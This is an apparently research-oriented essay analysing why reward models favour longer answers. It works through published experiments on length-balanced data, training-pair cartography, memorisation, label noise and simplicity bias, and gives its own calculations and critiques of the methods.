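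A reward model's training data seems to matter more than its date. In *Patterning in Practice*, a new model trained on the older Skywork pairs scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%, close to the scores of 2024 models. Small differences between published scores mean little, because the same model's score can vary widely between papers. InternLM2-20B's hard score is 50.7% in the original paper but 62.8% in a table in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *Open Rubric System* (2026) repeats all of that table's scores, including the 62.8%, so it is probably not an independent check.

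The model trained on Arena votes chose the richer style in about 85% of the easy and hard pairs, although Arena votes lean only slightly towards longer answers. This gap doesn't prove that the model exaggerates the lean, because even a calibrated model would choose the longer answer nearly every time if it couldn't spot the errors.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised it to 4.66, above the reward for the correct answer. If these rewards are log-odds, the long wrong answer has only a 54.5% chance of being preferred to the short right one. The preference for length is slight, but it decides the ranking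 because the error lowered the reward by only 0.01.

### More information or more words?

Why would the same models favour fuller answers in RM-Bench and penalise padded ones in GSM8K? Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, suggest that length matters mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. They write the quality that a judge sees in an answer as

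quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy.

To test this, they changed GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. More detailed answers written by GPT-4 won 65.8% of comparisons, while concise ones won 16.0%. Human judges agreed, choosing the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%.

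An error lowers desirability only if the judge notices it. The formula therefore predicts that a long wrong answer will beat a short right one when the error is hard to spot and the extra length adds information. If the extra length is only padding, it should not help.

This fits the newer models fairly well. RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries that leave out material in the detailed ones, while the longer GSM8K solutions mostly explain the same steps again. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 91.9% on RM-Bench when the right answer had the richer style, but fell from 84.9% to 71.0% on GSM8K when the right solution was padded. DeBERTa does not fit, because padding the right solution greatly raised its accuracy.

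The two tests also differ in subject and formatting, so they can't confirm the explanation. The instruction for the GSM8K rewrites asked for additional context, so some rewrites may contain new information. Hu and colleagues also found that their measure of information rises steadily with word count, which makes it hard to separate from length. Even if reward models choose long wrong answers because they contain more information, the choice is still a mistake, because the added information doesn't make the answer correct.

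Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They describe this as length bias, but their human judges had the same order of preference.

The models may still differ from people in how strongly they prefer longer answers. FsfairX scored ordinary answers 3.2 higher than concise ones on average, while people's choices correspond to log-odds of 2.1. It scored detailed answers 0.85 higher than ordinary ones, compared with log-odds of 0.47 for people. Both gaps suggest exaggeration, but even a calibrated model would show some gap if its score differences varied from pair to pair, because that variation pulls the overall win rate towards 50%.

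## Do reward models still learn length from length-balanced data?

Reward models mostly do not learn length from length-balanced data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length and trained new reward models on them. The correlation between reward and length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack but stayed strong on RLCD, the dataset with synthetic labels.

Hu and colleagues looked at 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. To remove this imbalance, Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length, in bins of 10 tokens. For example, if there were more pairs where the chosen answer was about 20 tokens longer than pairs where it was about 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two were the same size. They trained all their reward models starting from Llama-7B.

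| Dataset | Longer answer won, before balancing | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, balanced pairs | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

The accuracies are for held-out pairs. The correlations come from sets of eight answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt, so they do not describe the training pairs.

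The WebGPT result is weak evidence because the reward model was barely better than chance, and a model that scored answers at random would also show no correlation with length. Always picking the longer answer would have been more accurate. Stack is the better test because its balanced reward model still predicted 61.9% of the choices.

The smaller training set probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Balancing must discard at least the surplus of pairs in which the longer answer won, which is 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD. Unless the bins required much larger cuts, most pairs remained.

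On Stack, then, the reward model learned to favour length from its labels. We can't tell from this whether it had exaggerated the preference, because a calibrated model would also stop favouring length once its labels were balanced for length.

### What the loss does with balanced pairs

In balanced data the longer answer wins half the time at every difference in length, so the condition at the lowest loss becomes

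average of (p − ½) · Δlength = 0

where p is the model's probability that the longer answer wins and Δlength is how much longer it is. On the training pairs, the model should have no overall tendency to favour longer answers.

But the reward model can still give length a nonzero weight. Suppose the developer keeps all the pairs in which the shorter answer won and a fraction k of those in which the longer answer won. For every kind of pair, this multiplies the longer answer's odds by k, which adds log k to its log-odds. Because k is less than 1, log k is negative, and the reward model learns it as a penalty on length.

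In the earlier example, labellers ignored length, but the better answer was also the longer one in 80% of pairs, so the longer answer won 63.9% of the time. Balancing keeps 36.1/63.9, or 56.6%, of the pairs that it won. The natural logarithm of 0.566 is −0.57, and the weight on length falls by that amount however well the model judges quality:

| Model's view of quality | Weight on length, all pairs | Weight on length, balanced pairs |
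|---|---|---|
| Sees quality perfectly | 0 | −0.57 |
| Judges quality correctly in 80% of pairs | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Cannot see quality | 0.57 | 0 |

Balancing fully corrects the length bias of a reward model that can't detect quality at all. But a model that measures quality perfectly has no length bias to begin with, and balancing gives it a bias against long answers. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack may be a mild case of this.

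### A second experiment on WebGPT

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT with the same 10-token bins and newer starting models. These included two Vicuna models, which are versions of Llama 2 further trained on conversations shared by users.

| Starting model | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, balanced pairs | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, balanced pairs |
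|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.51 | −0.11 | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.27 | −0.04 | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.12 | 64.5% | 61.0% |

All three show the same pattern as Stack. They also address a question the first WebGPT experiment left open, because these reward models lost most or all of their correlation with length even though they learned something else.

Bu and colleagues also report errors separately for test pairs the longer answer won and those it lost. These figures imply that the ordinary Vicuna-7B reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 74% of test pairs, and the balanced one did so in about 48%, which is close to the even split expected from balanced labels.

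Their correlations seem to pool answers to different prompts, which can hide a preference among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a different repair, which adjusts the scores after training. Across five reward models, the repair cut the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the repair.

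*RRM* (2024) balanced its data less strictly, adding pairs instead of removing them. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs and in roughly half of the expanded set. When the resulting reward model picked the best of 8 or 64 answers, it picked shorter ones than the ordinary reward model did.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, sampled pairs from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer so that longer and shorter answers won at more equal rates, without matching how much longer or shorter they were. They also subtracted a length penalty from the margin, and their final policies did worse without it. This doesn't establish that the sampling left some length bias behind, because they subtracted the same penalty during training and when using the scores. A fully trained reward model that can measure length would learn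 to cancel the penalty, so any benefit must come from training that stopped before that point. The quality of the final policies also doesn't measure how strongly the rewards still correlated with length.

### Why did the correlation survive on RLCD?

The most likely explanation is that the answers used to measure the correlation differed from the training pairs. In RLCD, one answer in each training pair came from an instruction to be helpful and the other from an instruction to be unhelpful. One model wrote all eight answers in each test set in the same way, so they lacked this contrast.

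Bu and colleagues provide some support for this. They applied the Vicuna-7B reward model trained on balanced WebGPT pairs to two datasets it wasn't trained on. On Stack the correlation with length was −0.05, but on RM-static, a collection of dialogues, it was 0.32. (The ordinary reward model's correlations were 0.36 and 0.66.) The same network can therefore look unbiased on one set of answers and biased on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* accordingly defines reliance on a feature in a way that depends on the answers as well as the reward model.

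RM-static and the prompts in RLCD both come from a dialogue collection by the AI company Anthropic. In both cases where the reward model scored replies to these prompts, a clear correlation remained after balancing. Perhaps longer replies in such dialogues more often do what the user asked instead of dismissing the request. A reward model that had learned to reward helpfulness would then score longer replies higher without giving any weight to length itself.

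The example with balanced pairs shows how this could happen. The model that measures quality perfectly has a weight of 1 on quality and −0.57 on length. If the longer answer is better in 95% of new pairs, the model gives it an average 58% chance of being preferred, despite the length penalty. Rewards would then rise with length, and the developer might conclude that balancing had failed. The double rewrites of Reber and colleagues could help separate the effect of length from that of quality, since they compare longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

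A reward model could also still learn length from balanced data because the effect of length isn't linear. Balancing matches the difference in tokens, but a reward model may respond to something closer to the ratio. Suppose half the pairs contain answers of 10 and 30 tokens, and the longer one wins 70% of the time. The other half contain answers of 110 and 130 tokens, and the longer one wins 30% of the time. Every difference is 20 tokens and the longer answer wins half the pairs overall, so balancing would not change this dataset. Yet a reward model whose only feature is the natural logarithm of length would minimize its loss with a weight of 0.63, and would score the longer answer higher in every pair.

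This is more plausible for RLCD than for the other datasets, because its answers average only 45 tokens. Ten-token bins could also hide a larger relative length imbalance in RLCD, since ten tokens is 22% of an average RLCD answer but only 4% of an average Stack answer.

A preference for length inherited from the pretrained network seems less likely to be the main cause. Singhal and colleagues started all three reward models from Llama-7B, and two of them had slightly negative length correlations. The starting model may still make a small difference. On the same balanced WebGPT data, Bu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.12 with Llama-3-8B and −0.11 with Vicuna-7B, although chance differences between training runs could also explain a gap of that size.

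The synthetic labels may not be the cause, since RLCD also has the shortest answers and had the strongest original preference for length, and one dataset can't separate these explanations. Measuring the reward model's average probability for the longer answer on the balanced RLCD pairs themselves would help. If it is about 50%, the model learned no overall length preference on those pairs, and the correlation comes from the new answers. If it is much higher, the model favours longer answers even on pairs with balanced labels.

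### Policies trained with the balanced rewards

Both groups also used their balanced reward models to train policies with PPO. Singhal and colleagues left out WebGPT because its balanced reward model had such low accuracy.

| Training data | Starting length in tokens | With ordinary reward | With balanced reward | Balanced policy against ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, Singhal and colleagues | 203 | 257 | 148 | preferred 57% of the time |
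| RLCD, Singhal and colleagues | 59 | 94 | 82 | preferred 44% of the time |
| WebGPT, Bu and colleagues | 198 | 261 | 125 | won 25%, tied 30%, lost 45% |

On Stack and WebGPT, the policies wrote much shorter answers after reinforcement learning than before. We would expect this if balancing had made the reward model penalize length, since a reward that ignored length would not directly encourage shorter answers. On RLCD, the answers still grew longer, but by less than with the ordinary reward.

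The Stack result is the most encouraging. The judges were language models, which often favour long answers, yet they preferred answers that were 42% shorter. Part of the shorter answers' advantage may come from a limit of 256 tokens per answer. The ordinary policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, so nearly all of them ran up to the limit, and two of the three that Singhal and colleagues print stop mid-sentence. Being cut off was not a decisive handicap, though, because the same judges preferred the ordinary policy to the starting model 58% of the time.

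On WebGPT, the shorter answers lost more often than they won. GPT-4o judged the two policies about equal on prompts where people had chosen the shorter answer, with the balanced policy winning 30% and losing 34%. Where people had chosen the longer answer, the balanced policy won only 20% and lost 56%. Bu and colleagues conclude that the right length depends on the question, and that balancing shortens answers even where people have good reason to want longer ones.

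## Which training comparisons teach a reward model to use length?

No experiment has yet traced a reward model's preference for length to a particular group of training pairs. In principle, every pair whose answers differ in length affects the weight the model gives to length, and larger differences affect it more. When the model is equally uncertain about two pairs, one that differs by 200 tokens changes the weight twenty times as much as one that differs by 10. A minority of pairs with large length differences could therefore account for much of the preference. Singhal and colleagues suspected a different minority, the pairs that are easy for the model.

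### Mapping the training pairs

They looked for these pairs with dataset cartography, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2020. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researcher records how confident the model is in each example's label. The researcher then maps the examples by the model's average confidence and how much that confidence varies between epochs. On easy examples, the model's confidence is high and steady. The model gets some other examples wrong in every epoch, perhaps because their labels are wrong, and keeps changing its prediction on others.

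Singhal and colleagues made such maps for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, measuring confidence by how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. They trained for five epochs, compared with the usual one or two for their other reward models, and excluded the first epoch because it was noisy.

Most pairs had a margin that averaged near zero and hardly changed. The researchers grouped the pairs by average margin and calculated each group's length heuristic accuracy, which is how often the longer answer was the preferred one. It rose steadily with the margin. The longer answer had usually won in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer had usually won in pairs it got confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT. The researchers concluded that reward models struggle to learn from most pairs and may rely too much on a small set of easy ones in which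 length explains the preference.

Small margins can be appropriate when choices are hard to predict. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices. If all pairs were equally hard to predict, a calibrated model with that accuracy would give each pair a margin of 0.47.

### Any reward that tracks length would show this

The steady rise doesn't show which pairs taught the model to use length. In pairs the model ranks correctly, the longer answer won if and only if it scored higher, and in pairs it ranks incorrectly, the longer answer won if and only if it scored lower. Each group's length heuristic accuracy therefore shows only how often the longer answer scored higher at that margin. A reward equal to the word count would produce 100% in every group with a positive margin and 0% in every group with a negative one, without having learned from any pairs.

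Real reward models also respond to other things, which makes the pattern more gradual. Suppose margins and length differences follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ. In pairs whose margin is z standard deviations from zero, the longer answer should have won with probability

Φ(ρz / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The next table uses the correlations between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues measured on generated answers, 0.55 for Stack and 0.72 for WebGPT.

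| Margin, in standard deviations | Longer answer won, if ρ = 0.55 | Longer answer won, if ρ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9% | 2% |
| −1 | 26% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 74% | 85% |
| +2 | 91% | 98% |

These figures rise steadily, and more steeply for WebGPT, without any assumption about easy pairs.

Once the model has learned an easy pair, that pair also has little influence, because the slope of its loss is close to zero. In the earlier WebGPT example, the reward's only input is which answer is longer, and its best margin is 0.23. At that margin, each of the 55.7% of pairs that the longer answer won raises the weight with a slope of 0.443, and each of the other 44.3% lowers it with a slope of 0.557. The totals are equal, so the weight stays where it is, but each pair the model gets wrong has more influence than each pair it gets right. Easy pairs could matter more at the start of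 training, but the maps leave out the first epoch.

### Training on half of the pairs

Singhal and colleagues tested their explanation by training new reward models on about half of each dataset, the pairs they describe as low-confidence. They call this confidence-based truncation.

| Dataset | Correlation with length, all pairs | Correlation, selected half | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, selected half |
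|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 0.67 | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 0.31 | 70.0% | 59.5% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.57 | 80.0% | 77.2% |

Removing the easy pairs barely weakened the preference for length on WebGPT and RLCD, though it should have mostly eliminated the preference if those pairs had caused it. The preference fell further on Stack, but so did accuracy, to about 59.6%, the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer.

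It's unclear which pairs the new models were trained on. The paper defines the selected pairs as those with an average margin below one threshold and above a second, higher one, which is impossible. Replacing "and" with "or" would keep the confident pairs at both ends and discard the uncertain ones in the middle, the opposite of what the description says. The appendix mentions both kinds of run on RLCD. Removing the middle pairs left the shape of the map unchanged, while removing the easy pairs brought the margins closer to zero, as it had on WebGPT.

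The experiment also needs a control that trains on a random half of the pairs. Choosing pairs by their margins changes how often the longer answer wins in the data, because the longer answer won most of the pairs that the model gets confidently right. Removing only those pairs would make the remaining labels lean towards shorter answers.

On WebGPT, the policy's answers grew from 100 tokens to 141 after training with the truncated reward model and to 230 with the ordinary one, although the two models had similar correlations with length. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, so the truncated model may have scored longer answers higher by much smaller margins. On Stack and RLCD, the policies wrote answers of about the same length with either reward model (244 against 257 tokens on Stack, and 97 against 94 on RLCD).

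### Comparing seen and unseen pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues use counterfactual memorisation, which compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not. Unlike a cartography map, this measure can distinguish a pair that the model had to learn from one that it would have ranked correctly anyway. They left out all of a user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other choices.

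The two datasets differ in ways that matter for length. PRISM has 57,900 pairs. Its users rated each answer from 1 to 100, so the ratings show how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The answers to their opening prompts came from a pool of 21 language models. Community has 137,000 pairs, and its users picked the best of four answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to make memorisation visible, although one epoch gave the best results on held-out data. Over the extra epochs, accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. Their models therefore probably memorised more than reward models usually do. Even so, most pairs received a high probability whether or not the model had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare.

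To find out what made a pair easy to predict, they applied SHAP to the network they had fitted to the answers' features. SHAP divides each prediction among the features responsible for it. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution, regardless of direction.

| Feature group | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | Community, seen pairs | Community, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
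| Strength of people's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

On both datasets, length and complexity mattered about twice as much for unseen pairs as for seen ones. The strength of people's preference mattered more for seen pairs, so Verhoeven and colleagues think the models used their capacity to memorise on easy pairs.

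There are other explanations for the second result. For PRISM, the training loss included the strength of the preference. Verhoeven and colleagues used a method from the Llama 2 developers, with a term between 0 and 1 that depends on how far apart the user's two ratings were. Their printed formula adds this term to the margin, but the original method subtracts it, so that a strong preference requires a wider margin. When the term is 1, a pair that would otherwise reach a margin of 2.2 (a predicted probability of 90%) needs a margin of 3.2 (96%) to reach the same loss. The Llama 2 developers had reported that the term helped on clearly different answers and hurt on similar ones.

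Community has no such term, but it also has no ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered. If those users disagreed, no model could give all their choices a high probability, even if it had memorised them. Among pairs seen in training, those with a strong consensus would therefore get higher probabilities even if the model didn't favour them.

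Verhoeven and colleagues' suggestion that an ideal reward model would memorise the difficult pairs instead is also doubtful. When someone rates two answers almost equally, their choice between them may be partly random, so a model that memorised it would be learning noise.

### What the length figures show

The finding about length depends mainly on PRISM. The next table gives the correlation between how much longer the chosen answer was and the contribution of that difference to memorisation. A negative value means the models had to memorise a pair more when the shorter answer was chosen.

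| Measure of length | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | −0.95 | +0.07 |
| Tokens | −0.78 | −0.23 |
| Sentences | −0.76 | +0.25 |

All three measures agree on PRISM, but on Community they are weak and differ in direction. The Community results therefore give little support to the claim that reward models fall back on length for unseen pairs. Length contributed to the predictions there, but the models didn't consistently predict that the longer answer would win.

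One reason may be that a single model wrote all the answers in Community, whereas PRISM's answers came from 21 models that differed in both quality and typical length. Length in PRISM may therefore partly indicate which model wrote the answer. The analysis includes the model as its own feature, but it can't cleanly separate the effects of two correlated features. PRISM also contains empty and one-word answers. A reward model that scores full answers above empty ones is mostly right, though it will have to memorise the exceptions.

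Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these associations do not establish causes. Their scores also measure only how training on a pair changes the model's prediction for that pair, not its preference for length elsewhere. A more direct experiment would train one model without the pairs in which the preferred answer was more than, say, 200 tokens longer, and another without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. It would then compare the two models' preferences for length.

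### Random errors in the labels

Singhal and colleagues suspect that length bias becomes strong when a reward model can't learn clear features from most of its data. Unreliable labels may be one obstacle, but random labelling errors would not make the model with the lowest loss favour length.

Suppose that a random share e of the labels is wrong, with e below one half. If a correct label would favour answer A with probability p, the recorded label favours A with probability

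(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Errors therefore move every probability towards one half by the same factor, 1 − 2e. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so errors multiply μ by 1 − 2e and leave Σ unchanged. Every weight in the small-margin solution from earlier, θ = 2Σ⁻¹μ, shrinks by the same factor. With a quarter of the labels flipped, both quality and length have half their original weight. The model would still rank answers in the same order, and its correlation with length would not change.

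This is only approximate for larger margins. In the earlier example, where labellers gave quality a weight of 1.00 and length 0.20, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the best weights to 0.47 and 0.08. Length loses a slightly larger share of its weight than quality. If labellers had given length zero weight, its best weight would have stayed zero.

In a limited dataset, random errors can make length matter more. Chance errors in the weights stay about the same size while the real weights shrink, so the errors make up a larger share of the final reward. They are as likely to favour short answers as long ones, however. The calculation does not cover systematic mistakes. If tired labellers pick the longer answer without reading it, the labels contain a real preference for length, and the model should learn it.

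### Swapping labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of random label errors in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dialogue dataset with 160,800 training pairs. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained two networks for one epoch on each version. The runs used five random seeds for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

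If label errors scale margins by 1 − 2e, the average margin on test pairs should halve when 25% of the labels are wrong. It halved at 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Larger margins shrink by more than this factor (10% errors cut a margin of 4 to about 2), which may explain DeBERTa's result. Gemma's slower decline is harder to explain, and suggests that its training ended some way from the optimum.

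Wu reports that the correlation between reward and length grew from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. He concludes that a model trained on pure noise ranks answers by length. But the two figures are different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks. The Pearson correlations were:

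| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

By this measure, the model trained on random labels followed length no more closely than the one trained on clean labels. Wu attributes the final drop to the scores shrinking towards zero, but shrinking all scores by the same factor would not change a Pearson correlation. The relationship between length and score may be curved, or a few unusual answers may have distorted the correlation.

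Labels that are right only half the time contain no information about length, so the Spearman correlation of 0.39 still needs an explanation. It may arise partly because Wu pooled 17,104 answers to different prompts. With random labels, the loss is lowest when both answers to a prompt get the same score, but that score can be any value and can differ between prompts. If the network happens to give higher scores to prompts with long answers, the pooled correlation will be positive even though the model doesn't prefer the longer answer in any pair.

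A real length preference could also arise by chance. Among 160,800 random labels, the share won by the longer answer would typically differ from 50% by about an eighth of a percentage point. That would justify a reward margin of only about 0.005, but a Spearman correlation ignores the size of the differences, so even a margin this small could affect it. Another possible source is the starting network. Developers normally add a scoring layer with random weights, and its first scores may already rise or fall with length. Training on random labels would do little to remove that tendency from the score differences between prompts.

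Neither source favours long answers, so the sign of the correlation should vary from run to run. Wu doesn't say which network produced the 0.39 or whether it is an average over seeds. If all five DeBERTa runs had positive correlations, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because five random signs would all be positive only one time in 32.

The same experiment could show whether the preference exists within prompts. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half of its labels swapped picked answers that were no better than random ones, as scored by the model trained on clean labels. If its picks were consistently longer than the other answers to the same prompts, the model with swapped labels would have a real preference for length.

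The correlation's rise from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped is better evidence, because both figures use the same statistic. At the optimum, the correlation should hardly have risen. But the rise does not show that the reward for each extra word increased. That reward is proportional to the correlation multiplied by the spread of the scores, and the spread probably fell as the margins shrank. If the spread fell by more than 45%, the model gave each extra word less reward than it did with clean labels.

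Swapping 30% of the labels should reduce their overall preference for length to about 40% of its original strength. The reward for length would fall by the same proportion if the spread of the scores dropped by 78%. If the spread dropped by less, the reward model's preference for length weakened less than the preference in its labels. This would be a form of amplification, provided the correlation also holds within prompts.

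### Swapping easy and hard pairs

Wu also swapped labels in only the 30% of pairs with the highest margins (the easy pairs), or only the 30% with the lowest (the hard pairs). Swapping the hard pairs changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the easy pairs and 20% for the same number of random swaps. If easy pairs dominated training, swapping them should have had the largest effect.

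This seems to count against the explanation based on easy pairs, but it is difficult to reconcile with the loss. If the margins of a model trained on clean labels follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, in either direction, contribute nearly 80% of the evidence for its weights. The 30% closest to zero contribute less than 2%. Swapping the easy pairs should therefore reverse most of the model's preferences, while swapping the hard ones should hardly matter. Wu does not explain how he calculated the margins used to select the pairs, so the result can't show which pairs matter most.

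## Why would a network learn length before quality?

A network may learn length before quality because networks tend to learn easy features first, and length is much easier to extract from a text than quality is. It is less certain that this makes a reward model exaggerate length, because most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and artificial data, where the easy feature predicted the label far better than length predicts people's choices.

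### Simple features first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building classification tasks whose features they could rank by simplicity. Each example had 50 coordinates. One was linear, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. The other 49 were "slabs", in which the two classes alternated across five ranges of values, so a network needed four cut-offs. Every coordinate predicted the class perfectly by itself.

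To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which broke its link to the class. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slabs at once had no effect on their predictions. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing.

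In another version, the linear coordinate was right only 95% of the time, while the slabs (now with seven stretches) were still right every time. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate alone and scored about 95% on new examples, although they could have scored 100% by using the slabs. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the cases that the linear coordinate got wrong.

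Length resembles the linear coordinate, since a reward model can favour longer answers by comparing their lengths alone. Correctness is more like a slab, because changing one digit in a sum can make it wrong and changing another can make it right again. Judged by the measures used for reward models, the networks' reliance on the simple feature matched its raw association with the labels, which was 95%. But it far exceeded the adjusted association, because a network that used the slabs would not have needed the linear coordinate.

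Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. Reward models are much deeper and start from a language model that has already learned a lot about text.

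### Predictive features and available features

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a worse predictor because it was easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

The researchers generated examples from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the class 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so equally often or less often. A random mapping turned the two features into 100 input values. The researchers made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, which can represent either a wider range of values or more copies of the same information. In other runs, they made the core feature less available by hiding it behind random layers that the network had to undo.

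Some reliance on a shortcut is justified if it carries information, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on the shortcut

Both terms count only which class the model predicts, so the comparison does not confuse a slight tendency with a hard choice.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At 64 times the amplification and a predictivity of 85%, networks with more layers had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

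The effect also appeared in photographs. A network trained to recognise types of bird relied on the background more than the best classifier would, even though the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the effect. Networks pretrained on a large image collection showed it too, which matters because reward models are also pretrained.

Length is probably highly available to a reward model. The model normally computes its score at the last token, whose position depends directly on the answer's length. The numbers of sentences, list items and distinct words carry much of the same information, and this redundancy resembles Hermann and colleagues' amplification. But pretraining may also make some aspects of quality available, since a language model that can write a correct answer may already represent what makes it correct.

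*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its predictivity, meaning its correlation with the correct label. A feature that only weakly predicts the chosen answer, as length does in WebGPT, may therefore have a smaller early advantage in training than its simplicity suggests.

In the earlier example, where labellers ignore length but the better answer is usually the longer one, the weight on length rose to about 0.23 before returning to zero. A head start for length can make that peak higher. If length is so available that its weight adjusts almost at once, the weight jumps to 0.57, then falls back as the model learns quality.

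Throughout training, the model's average probability for the longer answer matches the share of pairs that the longer answer won, so even a model that stopped early would not exaggerate the raw association between length and winning. The linear reward in this example recovers if training continues, but Hermann and colleagues' nonlinear networks were still biased at the end of training.

### How one feature can starve another

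Gradient starvation would explain why a network might stay with the feature it learned first. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) later formally defined it. Under that definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second.

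The Bradley–Terry loss makes this possible because every feature depends on the same error. Let the margin come from length and quality,

margin = θ_L · ΔL + θ_Q · ΔQ

where ΔL and ΔQ are the differences between the chosen and the rejected answer. The slope of the loss for the quality weight is then

−[1 − σ(margin)] · ΔQ

At the start of training the margin is zero and the bracket is 0.5. If the model then learns to favour length enough that length alone gives the pair a margin of 3, the bracket falls to 0.047. The difference in quality between the answers hasn't changed, but the pair now raises the quality weight less than a tenth as much.

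This happens only in pairs where the longer answer won. Where the shorter answer won, length contributes −3 to the margin, the bracket rises to 0.953, and the model learns almost twice as much about quality from the pair as it did at the start. The overall effect depends on how often the longer answer wins. The next table assumes that quality is unrelated to length and that the model has so far learned only length, at its calibrated strength.

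| Longer answer wins | Calibrated margin | Bracket when the longer answer won | Bracket when the shorter answer won | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55.7% (WebGPT) | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 63.1% (RLCD) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 95.3% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

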